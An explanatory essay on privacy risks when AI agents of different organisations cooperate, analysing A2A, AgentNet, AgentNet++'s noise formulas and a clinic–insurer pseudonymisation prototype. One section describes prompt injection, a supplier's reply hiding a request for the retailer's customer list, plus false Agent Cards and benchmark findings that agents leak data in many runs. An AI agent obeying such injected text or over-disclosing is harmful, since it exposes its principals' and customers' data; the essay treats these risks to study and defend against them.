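# Data privacy when AI agents of different organisations work together: what local storage and minimal metadata sharing do and do not protect

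## What cooperating agents exchange, and who can see it

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps, calls tools and sends messages on behalf of a person or an organisation. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes a loop in which the model reasons about a goal, picks an action, observes the outcome and repeats until the task is done. Companies now let their agents deal with other companies' agents, often through an open standard, Agent2Agent (A2A). *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (Linux Foundation, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the standard and that it is in production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations.

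The standard way to protect privacy is for each organisation to keep its documents, records and agent memory on its own systems (local storage) and share only a little information about the task (task metadata): its description, the skills it needs, who handles it, when, and with what success. The research design AgentNet bases its privacy claim on this arrangement. A similar separation is central to A2A. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists as one of its goals that agents can exchange information "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools". How much privacy this separation protects depends on what the messages contain and who can read them.

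### One order, from discovery to result

IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives the example of a retailer restocking from a supplier. The retailer's inventory agent reads the company's own product and stock databases and notifies the retailer's order agent when a product runs low. The order agent then contacts suppliers' agents and places an order. Suppose the retailer needs 400 folding chairs.

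The errand uses two standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources, and in this example it runs only inside the retailer. A2A carries the messages between the companies. Google released A2A in April 2025, and its first stable version followed in March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation has hosted both standards since August 2026.

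The order agent first has to find a supplier. Every A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, skills, address and authentication method. The card is normally open to anyone at a fixed path on the company's web domain, though an agent can also get it from a registry. The supplier has therefore made public what its agent does, presumably on purpose. If the order agent uses a registry, the retailer also reveals to whoever runs it, perhaps unintentionally, that it is looking for a furniture supplier.

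To delegate the work, the order agent then sends a Message, which can hold text, a file, a link or structured data, and the supplier's agent opens a Task with an identifier and a status. The sender chooses the wording of the Message. The product, quantity, delivery address and date are enough to get a quotation, but a language model that has just processed the marketing calendar may well add that the chairs are for a promotion starting on Friday, and A2A will transmit that too.

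Messages also have an optional field named "metadata", which can hold whatever the sender puts in it. In one example in the specification, a request for nearby restaurants uses an optional location extension, and the metadata field holds the user's latitude and longitude with a timestamp. Most people would call that personal data. A company's promise to share only metadata can therefore be true and still tell customers very little about what it shares.

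The retailer sees almost nothing of what the supplier's agent does. As Ghumare describes the design, the client gets a card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through, while the other side's tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden. The supplier's agent may consult a warehouse system and a price list through MCP, and none of that traffic reaches the retailer. In this respect, local storage protects data well. However, the supplier's agent can also set the task to "input required". The order agent then has to send another message before the work continues, and each time it must decide again what to disclose.

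The result comes back as an Artifact, here perhaps a quotation in a PDF. The Task object also has a field for message history, and under the specification the agent doing the work determines which messages it keeps there. The remark about the promotion may therefore end up in the supplier's local storage.

What happens to a retailer's order depends on how the supplier has built its agent. Some agents have a long-term memory, a store of past interactions that they search when a new request arrives. The search commonly relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts, so that similar texts have similar lists. The agent converts the new request into an embedding and retrieves the stored entries whose embeddings are closest to it. If one retailer orders folding chairs and a rival asks for them next month, the agent may retrieve the first retailer's order. Lahjouji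 and Colaco warn in general terms that what an agent writes to memory in one session can surface in another user's session. Storing only the embeddings would give little protection, since attackers can recover text from them.

### Five positions from which to learn something

Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, follows an A2A task like this one on the assumption that nobody but the two agents can read the content, and still finds onlookers who learn something at every stage. Dangol's onlookers are passive. If active attackers join them, the retailer has five positions to think about:

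- A partner that receives messages. The supplier reads everything the order agent writes to it. Encryption in transit is no help, because the supplier is the addressee.
- A partner that asks questions. Huang and Habler (2025), in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, describe a client that sends many crafted requests and deduces from the replies how the model behind an agent behaves. They rate this as unlikely but potentially serious, and recommend limits on the number of requests.
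- A malicious tool or agent. Whatever the order agent writes into a tool call goes to the tool's operator, who may be a third party. An attacker can also pose as a trusted company with a false Agent Card.
- A registry or relay. The registry sees who looked up whom. A relay, meaning any gateway or broker that forwards messages, sees the sender, the recipient, the timing and the volume, and it may see the content as well unless the partners encrypt from end to end.
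- A network observer. Someone watching the connection sees the two addresses and the time, length and direction of each message.

The partners and the malicious tool get the content, while the registry, the relay and the network observer mostly get what Dangol calls the communication graph, the record of which agent contacts which, when, how often and with how much data. Dangol argues that protecting the content and protecting the graph are independent problems, so a company can solve one completely without addressing the other. The onlookers may also pool what they have, and none of them needs to break into the retailer's database to get it.

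A malicious tool or agent can also use prompt injection, which means placing text in something an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes how an agent combines a model with memory, outside data and tools, and so locates the risk in a single context that mixes information from different owners and trust domains. The order agent reads its employer's instructions and the supplier's reply in that same context. If the reply contains a hidden request for the customer list, the agent may comply, using the retailer's own permissions.

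### Where data sits and where information goes

In each of these cases, data leaks as it is passed on. The retailer's stock database can stay in its own data centre, with its access rules intact, while an authorised agent reads a row and writes its contents into a message. Lahjouji and Colaco contrast this with older chatbots, where an organisation could enforce privacy at one point by filtering the final answer. An agent can give data away in its queries, the arguments it passes to tools, the notes it writes to memory and its messages to other agents, all before there is a final answer to filter.

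Some of these flows are the purpose of the cooperation, since a supplier needs the details of an order to provide the chairs. We therefore need a standard for telling a leak from a useful disclosure. The usual one is contextual integrity, from Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), which ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information. Later work describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions of sharing. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), all five must conform to those norms. Under this standard, a leak occurs when information reaches a recipient who was not entitled to it.

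Whether a fact passes this test can depend on the message it appears in. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which is appropriate to share when arranging a delivery but not in a product-support request. An agent's permission to read something therefore does not include permission to pass it on to a third-party tool.

*PrivacyFlow* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which agents get this wrong, all of which can be illustrated with the chairs. The agent may send the protected fact, or more detail than the task requires, as with the remark about the promotion. It may send an acceptable message to too wide an audience, such as a group thread that includes other suppliers. Or it may leave the fact out but give the recipient enough context to work it out, for example, that chairs, parasols and disposable barbecues are all due at the same shop on the same Thursday.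 A filter that scans outgoing text for secrets is unlikely to catch this third kind of leak, because the text doesn't contain the secret.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often agents break such norms by running 12 agents on 936 workplace tasks in email, documents and other applications. Depending on the agent, between 32.5% and 94.4% of single runs leaked information. Running each task five times added 4 to 19 percentage points. These were office tasks rather than dealings between companies, so the rates may not carry over. Still, the results make it hard to assume that an agent able to complete a task will also withhold what it should.

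### Federated learning, an earlier promise of the same kind

Researchers have had a similar argument about federated learning, in which several parties, such as hospitals, train one model together. Each party computes on its own records and sends out only an update, typically a gradient, which is a long list of numbers showing how the model's error responds to a change in each of its weights. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) rebuilt training data from gradients, which people had long believed were safe to share. Their attack starts with a random image and a random label, computes the gradient that this pair would produce, and adjusts the pair step by step until its gradient matches the one the victim sent. The resulting image is nearly a copy of the victim's. The attack also recovered the main content of sentences almost word for word. Adding noise to the gradients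 stopped the attack, but only when the noise was strong enough to cut accuracy on an image benchmark from 76.3% to about 45%. Discarding more than a fifth of the gradient values also worked, and the team considered that the best defence.

Differential privacy also usually relies on noise. It sets a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about any one record. The output should look almost the same whether or not that record was in the data. A parameter sets how similar the outputs must be, and stricter settings reduce accuracy. Privacy losses add up over several releases, and the total can be calculated in advance. Adding noise to a gradient provides differential privacy only if there is also a limit on how much any single record can contribute.

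For images, later work suggests the threat is smaller. Zhu and colleagues attacked untrained networks, which they had modified because their method needs smooth functions. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, found that an attack of this type performs poorly when participants use larger batches and train for several steps before sending an update. A server that tampers with the model gets better results, but in their view participants can easily detect the changes. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, judge image reconstruction improbable in modern, performance-optimised configurations, even when the update comes from a single image. Their conclusion assumes that the server follows the rules and has no model already trained on similar images. They leave open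 whether it applies to other kinds of data.

The risk looks worse for text. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) recovered meaningful text from language-model gradients averaged over as many as 128 samples, although averaging on that scale is supposed to hide individual records. They used public datasets, including film reviews, and did not run a full test against differential privacy. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) adds a further problem, leakage that accumulates over several rounds of communication. A server can also tamper with the model it shares. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) altered a shared model so that even the small updates of a lightweight training method carried private data back to the server in recoverable form. They are also less confident that anyone would notice, since users often download a model without any formal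 check. This seems compatible with the more reassuring view, because tampering may still be easy to detect for a participant who looks.

Cooperating agents have less protection than the hospitals in one respect, because they send each other ordinary sentences that the recipient can read directly. An attacker must do substantial work to reconstruct a patient record from a gradient.

This uncertainty affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information, which such an attack could expose to the other participant, and the pilot ended without an extension. Swedish regulators have since become more supportive of federated learning as a way to help organisations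 share data responsibly, provided someone assesses the specific risks.

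## AgentNet: a design that keeps knowledge local and shares task information

AgentNet is a research design in which AI agents hand tasks to one another without a central coordinator. Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) propose it partly to protect privacy. Many multi-agent systems have a coordinator that distributes the work, and companies hesitate to show their data to one that someone else runs. In AgentNet, each agent keeps its knowledge local, "sharing only minimal task-relevant metadata". Yang and colleagues add that data flows only between agents that need to deal with each other, and that each agent's memory is limited, so old entries are dropped. They released the paper in April 2025 and still promised "privacy-preserving collaboration across organizations" in the abstract for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year.

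### What travels with a task

Each agent has a router, which decides what to do with an incoming task, and an executor, which does the work. Both run on a language model. A task is a triple, $t = (o, c, p)$, where $o$ is a description in natural language, $c$ is a list of numbers for the skills the task requires, and $p$ is its priority. AgentNet derives $c$ from the description, using fixed rules for simple tasks and a language model for compound ones. It then compares $c$ with every agent's capability vector $c_i$, a list of numbers for how good that agent is at each kind of work, and picks the closest match:

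$$a_{\text{initial}} = \arg\max_{a_i}\ \text{sim}(c, c_i)$$

The chosen agent's router can forward the task unchanged, split it, or execute all of it. If it splits the task, the agent does the parts that suit it and passes on the rest with its results. It does not share its reasoning about how it divided the task. Yang and colleagues chose this partly to stop errors from spreading, but it also limits what partners see.

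Only the required skills and the priority in the triple are metadata in the ordinary sense. The description has to contain whatever the next agent needs to do the work, because the triple has no other place for it. If the task is a maths problem, the description contains the problem itself.

It is also unclear who makes the comparison. The paper attributes it to "the system", but someone has to read the description and hold all the capability vectors before any agent has the task. It is equally unclear who holds AgentNet's table of weights, which has one weight for every pair of agents, raised when a handover between them goes well. If one party hosts this table, that party has a communication graph with success rates, and AgentNet has something close to a coordinator after all. If every agent has a copy, every partner can see it.

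The capability vectors reveal something too. After each task, an agent updates its own vector:

$$c_i^{\text{new}} = \beta\, c_i^{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta c_i$$

Here $\Delta c_i$ is the ability the agent showed in that task, and $\beta$ sets how much past scores count. A partner who knows $\beta$ and sees the vector before and after the task can solve for $\Delta c_i$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.9 and a law firm's score for insolvency work rises from 0.50 to 0.54. Then $\Delta c_i$ was (0.54 − 0.45) / 0.1 = 0.9, so the partner can tell that the firm has just handled an insolvency matter well.

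### A bank asks for a contract review

Suppose a bank wants to know whether its loan agreement with a shipping company lets it demand early repayment if the founder sells, and what tax would follow. Its agent writes a task description that contains the agreement, the borrower's name, the €40 million sum and the date of the credit committee meeting. Assume the bank's agent makes the first comparison and picks a consultancy. The consultancy's agent forwards the task to a law firm. The law firm's agent splits the task, answers the legal question and sends the tax question to an accountancy firm, whose agent answers it.

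| Organisation | What its agent receives | What its agent can store |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The other agents' capability vectors; the final answer | Its own request and its choice of recipient |
| Consultancy (forwards) | The full description, including the agreement; the skills required; the priority; the other agents' capability vectors | The description and its decision to forward |
| Law firm (splits) | The same items as the consultancy | The description, its decision to split and its legal opinion |
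| Accountancy firm (executes) | The tax question, the skills it requires and the priority; the law firm's findings; probably the full description; the other agents' capability vectors | The question, the findings, any description it received and its own answer |

AgentNet's algorithm keeps the task description and the accumulated results together, so an agent that receives a subtask probably receives at least some of this information too, but Yang and colleagues do not specify how much.

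The consultancy read the whole agreement but contributed nothing, which can easily happen in AgentNet. In the paper's worked example, five agents handle a question about the correct order of adjectives. Three forward it unchanged, the fourth splits it, and the fifth confirms the answer. Sharing the full text this way is harmless for a grammar question, but with a loan agreement it would be better to send only the required skills and the priority until an agent accepts the task, and then release the description.

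Yang and colleagues ran their agents on commercial language models through an API, so each model's provider also processed the text. If the three firms did the same, each with a different provider, the agreement would reach six outside organisations.

### Whose knowledge is in a local memory

An AgentNet agent learns by storing what it has done. Each memory entry holds the query, the context so far and the action the agent took. An agent stores only its own steps, but the context includes other agents' earlier results. The law firm's local memory therefore contains the bank's loan agreement, and the accountancy firm's contains the law firm's opinion. Information is stored locally by whoever did the work, who often doesn't own it.

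Law firms file papers by client and owe each client a duty of confidence, whereas AgentNet retrieves entries by similarity and gives the closest ones to the language model as examples. One bank's loan agreement may therefore turn up in work for another bank. A partner organisation can also extract such entries deliberately, as a later section explains.

Pruning does little about this, because it doesn't take confidentiality into account. When a memory is full, the agent uses its language model to choose the least useful entry, based on how often it has used each one, how recent it is and how unusual it is. An unusual agreement that the agent consults often would presumably stay longest. In their tests with growing numbers of agents, Yang and colleagues capped only the executors' memories, at up to 40 entries, and left the routers' memories without a limit. A router's memory can include tasks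 that the agent merely forwarded, so the consultancy could keep the loan agreement indefinitely. Lahjouji and Colaco mention an older idea that might help, sticky policies, which are usage rules that travel with the data from one organisation to another, but AgentNet's memory entries have no field for them.

### What the experiments measured

Yang and colleagues tested accuracy on 140 mathematics problems from MATH, 100 logic questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and 100 tasks from API-Bank, which requires agents to call software tools. With three agents running on DeepSeek-V3, AgentNet scored 92.86% on MATH, 94% on BBH and 30% on API-Bank, the best result on each test by at most two points. Training, during which the agents fill their memories and adapt their connections, made a larger difference, raising accuracy on GPT-4o-mini from 77.86% to 85% on MATH and from 76% to 86% on BBH. An organisation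 that made its agent forget partners' tasks might lose some of that gain, although the figures do not separate the effect of memory from that of the connections.

AgentNet's privacy claim rests on its architecture alone, because no experiment measured leakage. The same team ran all the agents, and every agent was meant to read the questions, which came from public benchmarks, so no agent had to decide what to withhold. Skianis (2025), in *Review of "AgentNet"*, also notes the lack of a data exposure measurement and adds that the paper assumes all agents cooperate honestly, though partners in different companies may have reasons to cheat. Xu (2025), in another signed review, asked for a discussion of attacks on agents in separate networks.

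### What local storage does protect

A break-in at one firm exposes less data under AgentNet than it could on a shared platform. On a shared platform, the bank's loan files, the law firm's precedents and the accountancy firm's client records would all be in one place, and one stolen password could expose them together. With AgentNet, each firm keeps its own records, so an intruder at the accountancy firm gets that firm's records and some fragments of its partners' tasks, but not the bank's loan book.

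Each organisation also decides who may read its files and how long to keep them, and it can leave the network without asking an operator to return its data. If each agent does its own routing, no single party sees every task. Skianis considers the lack of a central server a strength for sensitive work between companies. However, each organisation controls only its own copy of the data. The bank can delete the loan agreement from its systems, but AgentNet gives it no way to delete the entries in the other firms' memories.

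### AgentNet++ and its noise

Nalagatla (2025), in *Hierarchical Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination with Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Sharing*, accepts part of this criticism, writing that AgentNet has no formal privacy guarantee and that its agents may expose sensitive information when they exchange knowledge. AgentNet++, an extended design from December 2025, groups agents into clusters and uses Gaussian noise and secure aggregation to protect the knowledge that members of a cluster share. Nalagatla reports differential privacy with ε = 1.0 and δ = 10⁻⁵, with a 2.1% loss in accuracy.

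To see what these numbers promise, take two datasets $x$ and $x'$ that differ in one record. A randomised procedure $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

$$P[M(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(x') \in E] + \delta$$

With ε = 1, one record can make an output at most 2.72 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Someone who first thought there was a 50% chance that the record was in the data could become at most about 73% sure.

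Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, set out the usual way to achieve this for a computation whose result is a list of numbers. Its sensitivity, Δ, is the largest distance that a change of one record can put between two results. The mechanism adds random noise from a normal distribution to each number, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

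For Nalagatla's values of ε and δ, the standard formula gives about 4.84Δ. The usual proof covers only ε below 1, but Balle and Wang give an exact condition for any ε. At ε = 1.0, that condition requires about 3.73Δ, so the standard formula still adds enough noise.

Nalagatla's formula for sharing knowledge $K$ is slightly different:

$$K^{\text{priv}} = K + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 \cdot \Delta K), \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

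The second term in the brackets is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so it should contain the square of the sensitivity ΔK, but it contains ΔK itself. If ΔK is 1, this makes no difference, and if ΔK is smaller, the formula adds more noise than necessary. But if ΔK is 100, the standard deviation is about 48 instead of 484, and by the exact condition the real ε is about 10.4, not 1.0. The error may be only in the paper and not in the software. Nalagatla gives no value for ΔK, so readers cannot tell whether the error affected the reported result.

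An error of this kind has invalidated a privacy guarantee before. Researchers at Amazon Alexa published ADePT, a method that turns a sentence into a vector, shortens the vector to a maximum length $C$, adds noise and turns the result back into text. They calculated the sensitivity as $2C$, the greatest straight-line distance between two such vectors. Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, showed that the type of noise they used requires sensitivity to be measured by the sum of the differences in all $n$ coordinates, which can reach $2C\sqrt{n}$. For vectors of 32 to 1,024 numbers, the true sensitivity is about 6 to 32 times the published one, so ADePT was not differentially private. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written for the US standards institute NIST, warn of common pitfalls in implementing the mathematics.

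Secure aggregation is meant to let a group learn the sum of its members' numbers without seeing any single contribution. In a typical protocol, each pair of members agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts, so the random numbers cancel in the total. Nalagatla cites such a protocol, but the paper's formula is only a weighted sum of the noisy contributions, modulo a large prime. It does not include the random numbers that would hide each contribution from whoever computes the sum. Secure aggregation also requires contributions that can be added together, so it does not work on sentences.

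AgentNet++ adds noise to "knowledge" ($K$), but Nalagatla never defines the term or names the language model or datasets behind the 2.1%. The algorithm that splits tasks and assigns the parts to agents adds no noise, so the bank's loan agreement would travel through AgentNet++ much as it does through AgentNet.

### One hundred exchanges

Even with the right amount of noise, an ε of 1.0 means little unless we know how many exchanges it covers. According to Nalagatla's own theorem, both ε and δ add up over successive exchanges. If each exchange has ε = 1.0, then 100 exchanges that draw on the same record have a total ε of 100 and a total δ of 0.001. The factor $e^{100}$ has 44 digits, so the bound no longer guarantees any meaningful privacy. If 1.0 is instead the total for all 100 exchanges, each exchange gets an ε of only 0.01 and needs at least a hundred times as much noise. The paper does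 not specify whether 1.0 applies to each exchange or to the total.

Simple addition is too pessimistic for Gaussian noise. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, explains a more exact method of accounting. For each exchange, compute

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

and add up the values of ρ. With σ = 4.84Δ, one exchange has a ρ of 0.0213 and 100 exchanges have 2.13. Converting back at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives a total ε of about 10.4. This is far better than 100, but the person who began with even odds could now become 99.997% sure. It is also the same figure as for the faulty formula with ΔK = 100, since one exchange with a tenth of the proper noise costs as much privacy as 100 exchanges with all of it. To keep the total at its level for a single exchange, each of the 100 needs ten times the noise.

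The estimate of total privacy loss depends a good deal on the accounting method. The advanced composition theorem in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) is a well-known alternative to simple addition and is useful when each ε is small. For 100 exchanges at ε = 1, it gives a total ε of about 220, which is worse than the 100 from simple addition.

A system can limit its total privacy loss in advance. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that sets a maximum number of private calls, counts every retry and stops at the cap. In one example, the agent generates prompts with at most 32 calls at ε = 0.025 each, so the total ε is at most 0.8. Partners in an open-ended working relationship would find this harder, because they don't know in advance how many questions they will have.

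### What counts as one record in a text

All these calculations require a value for Δ. For a count of patients, Δ is 1, because adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. A loan agreement has no such obvious unit to add or remove. Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026) explain in *PIMENTO* that a sensitive fact in a text may span several sentences, appear as a paraphrase or emerge only from a combination of harmless facts.

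The unit we choose determines what is protected. *Synopsis* (2025), which looks for trends in large collections of messages, treats two collections as neighbours if they differ by one message. It represents each message as an embedding of limited length, so Δ is finite. A one-message unit suits a collection of thousands, where one message more or less hardly matters, but the bank is sending a single agreement and wants an answer about it. Protecting everything that one person wrote is a stronger choice, but *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that a secret can be spread over the texts of several people. If the founder's plan to sell appears in emails from both the founder and a broker, removing either person's emails leaves the secret in place.

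The bank could also protect its text before sending it to anyone. Every possible document then counts as a neighbour of every other, which, according to *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025), forces users to accept a high ε if they want sensible text. To see roughly why, suppose the bank sends an embedding of 1,024 numbers with a maximum length of 1. Two such embeddings can be 2 apart, so ε = 1 requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 9.7 to each number. The noise as a whole then has a length of about 310, compared with at most 1 for the embedding.

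*Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization* (2025) shows how noise can distort a sentence. In the original, the writer describes an important new chapter in their life that will last for a long time. At ε = 1.6, the output begins "I position awhile calculations disallowed habit expectations". At ε = 3, it is nearly readable but says the new chapter will last "for a short time". A lawyer could hardly work with either version, though ε values from different methods are not directly comparable.

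*Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) defines differential privacy for the dataset an agent can read. For every prompt, any given reply must be about equally likely whether or not any one record is in that dataset. This could limit what the bank learns about the law firm's other clients, but it does not protect the bank's agreement, which is part of the prompt.

Sadia and colleagues avoid the problem by moving the contents of the texts into a database and using it to answer statistical questions with added noise. A hospital could use this method to count the patients whose symptoms worsened after they started a new drug. It would not help a lawyer who needs the exact wording of a clause.

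Noise suits AgentNet's capability vectors better because they are already numbers. If scores run from 0 to 1, there are seven skills and β is 0.9, one task can move a vector by at most 0.1 × √7, or about 0.26. Hiding that task at ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is more than the range of the scores. If β is 0.99, the required standard deviation falls to about 0.13, and partners could probably still tell a strong law firm from a weak one. However, the vectors would then adapt more slowly to what an agent has learned, and each new publication would still add to the total ε.

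## A clinic, an insurer and a specialist: pseudonymous tokens and written summaries

Noise makes a text hard to use for a partner that has to read it. Another common method keeps the text readable but replaces the person's name with a pseudonymous token, a code that can be linked to the person only with a key or a matching table. *Distributed Agent Reasoning Across Independent Systems With Strict Data Locality* (Vaughan and Vaughan, 2025) describes a small prototype that uses such tokens between a clinic, an insurer and a network of specialists. Vaughan and Vaughan write that none of the agents "receives or reconstructs patient identity".

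Each organisation runs its own copy of Orpius, a platform for AI agents, with its own files, tools and passwords. An agent can reach another organisation only through an operation that organisation has opened to it. The agents write to each other in short paragraphs of ordinary English.

Suppose a user asks the clinic's agent to confirm cover for patient CLN-0001. The agent looks up the patient's symptoms and earlier treatment, computes a token from the patient number, and sends the insurer's agent the token, a clinical summary and the proposed treatment. The insurer's agent finds the token in its enrolment file and checks the rules of that patient's plan. If cover depends on whether the treatment is medically appropriate, it sends the specialist's agent a summary without the token. The specialist's agent consults its guidelines and returns a recommendation. The insurer's agent then sends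 the clinic a combined answer.

### What the token hides

The clinic computes the token with HMAC-SHA256, a standard function that combines a text with a secret key. It is built on SHA-256, a hash function, which turns a text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the text. HMAC applies the hash function $H$ twice and mixes in the key $k$ each time:

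$$\text{HMAC}(k, t) = H\big((k \oplus \text{opad}) \,\|\, H((k \oplus \text{ipad}) \,\|\, t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the patient number in capitals, with stray spaces removed. The key is padded to a standard length, and ⊕ combines it bit by bit with one of two fixed patterns (ipad and opad). The symbol ‖ joins two strings.

The key is necessary because patient numbers are easy to guess. In the sample data they consist of "CLN-" and four digits, so there are at most 10,000. If the clinic used SHA-256 alone, anyone with a token could hash all 10,000 in well under a second and see which one matched. With HMAC they would also need the key, and a long random key is practically impossible to guess. The clinic keeps its key in a secret store, and the platform never sends it to the language model's provider. But the model processes the patient number and the clinical record, so the provider receives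 both if the clinic uses a hosted model.

The same number and key always produce the same HMAC token, so requests about the same patient can be linked. If the clinic asks about physiotherapy in March, a knee injection in June and an operation in November, anyone who can read the messages can link all three without the key. If the clinic used one key for two insurers, the insurers could also compare their files. Vaughan and Vaughan suggest separate keys for different insurers as future work, which would prevent this. They also mention temporary codes issued by the insurer, which could stop a relay from linking the requests. The insurer could still link them, since it has to know whose cover it is checking.

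### What the insurer can look up

The insurer doesn't need to reverse the token, because its enrolment file lists each token beside an insurance number, a plan and a status. In the sample file, the first token belongs to insurance number INS-441122, with an active PLAN-A. An insurer normally knows the name and address behind an insurance number, so it can add the clinical summary to a named customer's file. The token hides only the clinic's internal patient number from the insurer.

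Vaughan and Vaughan write that the insurer does not store the token beyond the immediate evaluation, but the enrolment file is a stored list of tokens. They don't explain how the tokens got there. Presumably the clinic once sent each token with something the insurer recognised, such as a name or an insurance number. Alternatively, the insurer has the key and the patient numbers and can reverse every token. Either way, the organisations must have exchanged identifying information before the first message.

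An insurer has to know who a customer is to check their cover, so this disclosure may be appropriate. But it means the patient's privacy from the insurer depends on what the summary contains.

### No shared rows, but the same content

The paper also makes its privacy claim in mathematical form. If $D_i$ is the dataset of organisation $i$ and $m_{i\to j}$ is its message to organisation $j$, then

$$D_i \cap m_{i\to j} = \emptyset$$

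This means the message and the dataset have no element in common. Vaughan and Vaughan conclude that no organisation can infer another's dataset, because every message is a "lossy projection" of local information. Readers can check this against the sample files and the example message for CLN-0001.

| Item | Clinic's files | Message to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient number | CLN-0001 | Token |
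| Name and date of birth | Marina Kovacs (fictional), 12 August 1968 | Absent |
| Severity | Moderate | Moderate |
| Duration | 12 weeks | Absent, although the agent's instructions ask for it |
| Limitation | Difficulty with stairs and prolonged standing | Pain limits stairs and prolonged standing |
| Earlier treatment | Anti-inflammatory painkillers for two weeks; home exercises | The same |

The message contains no row of the file, so the formula holds, yet the message repeats most of the clinical record almost word for word. The formula would still hold if the clinic translated its entire file into French and sent that. An intersection contains only elements that are identical in both sets, so it leaves out any fact that has been reworded.

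Mutual information would be a better test. Let $R$ be the patient's record and $H(R)$ its entropy, which is a recipient's uncertainty about the record, measured in bits. The message $m$ reduces this uncertainty by

$$I(R; m) = H(R) - H(R \mid m)$$

The result is zero only if the message reveals nothing about the record to the recipient. Three of the five sample patients have moderate symptoms, one has mild symptoms and one has severe symptoms. A recipient who knows only these proportions has roughly 1.37 bits of uncertainty about a patient's severity. The message includes the severity, which removes that uncertainty. The message is lossy because it omits the duration, but this does not protect the severity.

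The insurer's replies can reveal its records too. In the sample rules, PLAN-A covers a knee injection after six weeks of physiotherapy and a failed trial of simple painkillers, PLAN-B requires only the failed trial, and PLAN-C does not cover the injection. A clinic that knows these rules can work out a patient's plan from a single answer that states the conditions for coverage.

Under a second formula, the message contains no identity. In practice, this depends on the language model that writes the message following its instruction never to transmit identity. Vaughan and Vaughan ran only a few manual tests, on synthetic data. They say that they did no adversarial testing, and they list prompt injection, malicious summaries, leaked identifiers and inference across systems among the risks they did not assess.

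### What the specialist doesn't learn

The design protects the patient much better from the specialist, who receives no name, number or token. Many people have moderate knee pain, and without a token the specialist cannot easily tell whether two enquiries concern the same patient. The protection would be weaker for a rare disease, or if the specialist obtained the clinic's file. Of the five sample patients, three have moderate symptoms, two of those have trouble with both stairs and standing, and only one of those two did home exercises, so these details together match a single patient.

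In the prototype, the insurer sits between the clinic and the specialist, so it gets both the token and the symptoms. The patient could get similar protection from the insurer if the clinic consulted the specialist directly and sent the insurer only the token, the proposed treatment and the specialist's recommendation. The insurer might object that a clinic has an interest in getting its treatments approved, and insist on choosing the specialist or auditing some cases.

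The summary in the prototype discloses more than the insurer's rules require. Some requests need no clinical details. All three sample plans cover a course of physiotherapy without conditions, so the insurer needs to know only the customer's plan and the treatment. For an injection under PLAN-A, the clinic could confirm that the patient meets the plan's two conditions and leave out the rest.

### Whether a token takes data outside the law

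The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous data. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice considered whether pseudonymised data are personal data.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority for failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español for comments on possible compensation. It sent some of the pseudonymised comments to the advisory firm Deloitte without first telling the people who wrote them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. A lower court annulled that finding.

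The Court of Justice set the annulment aside and sent the case back. Its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), explains that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. If pseudonymisation effectively prevents a recipient from identifying the people concerned, the data may not be personal for that recipient. *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (Data Protection Report, 2025) notes that this can apply to Deloitte only if the firm is not in a position to "lift" the pseudonymisation. The Court assessed the duty to inform, however, from the SRB's point of view when the SRB collected the comments, so the duty applied whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. A clinic also collects data directly from its patients, so it should tell them who will receive the data, however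 good its tokens are.

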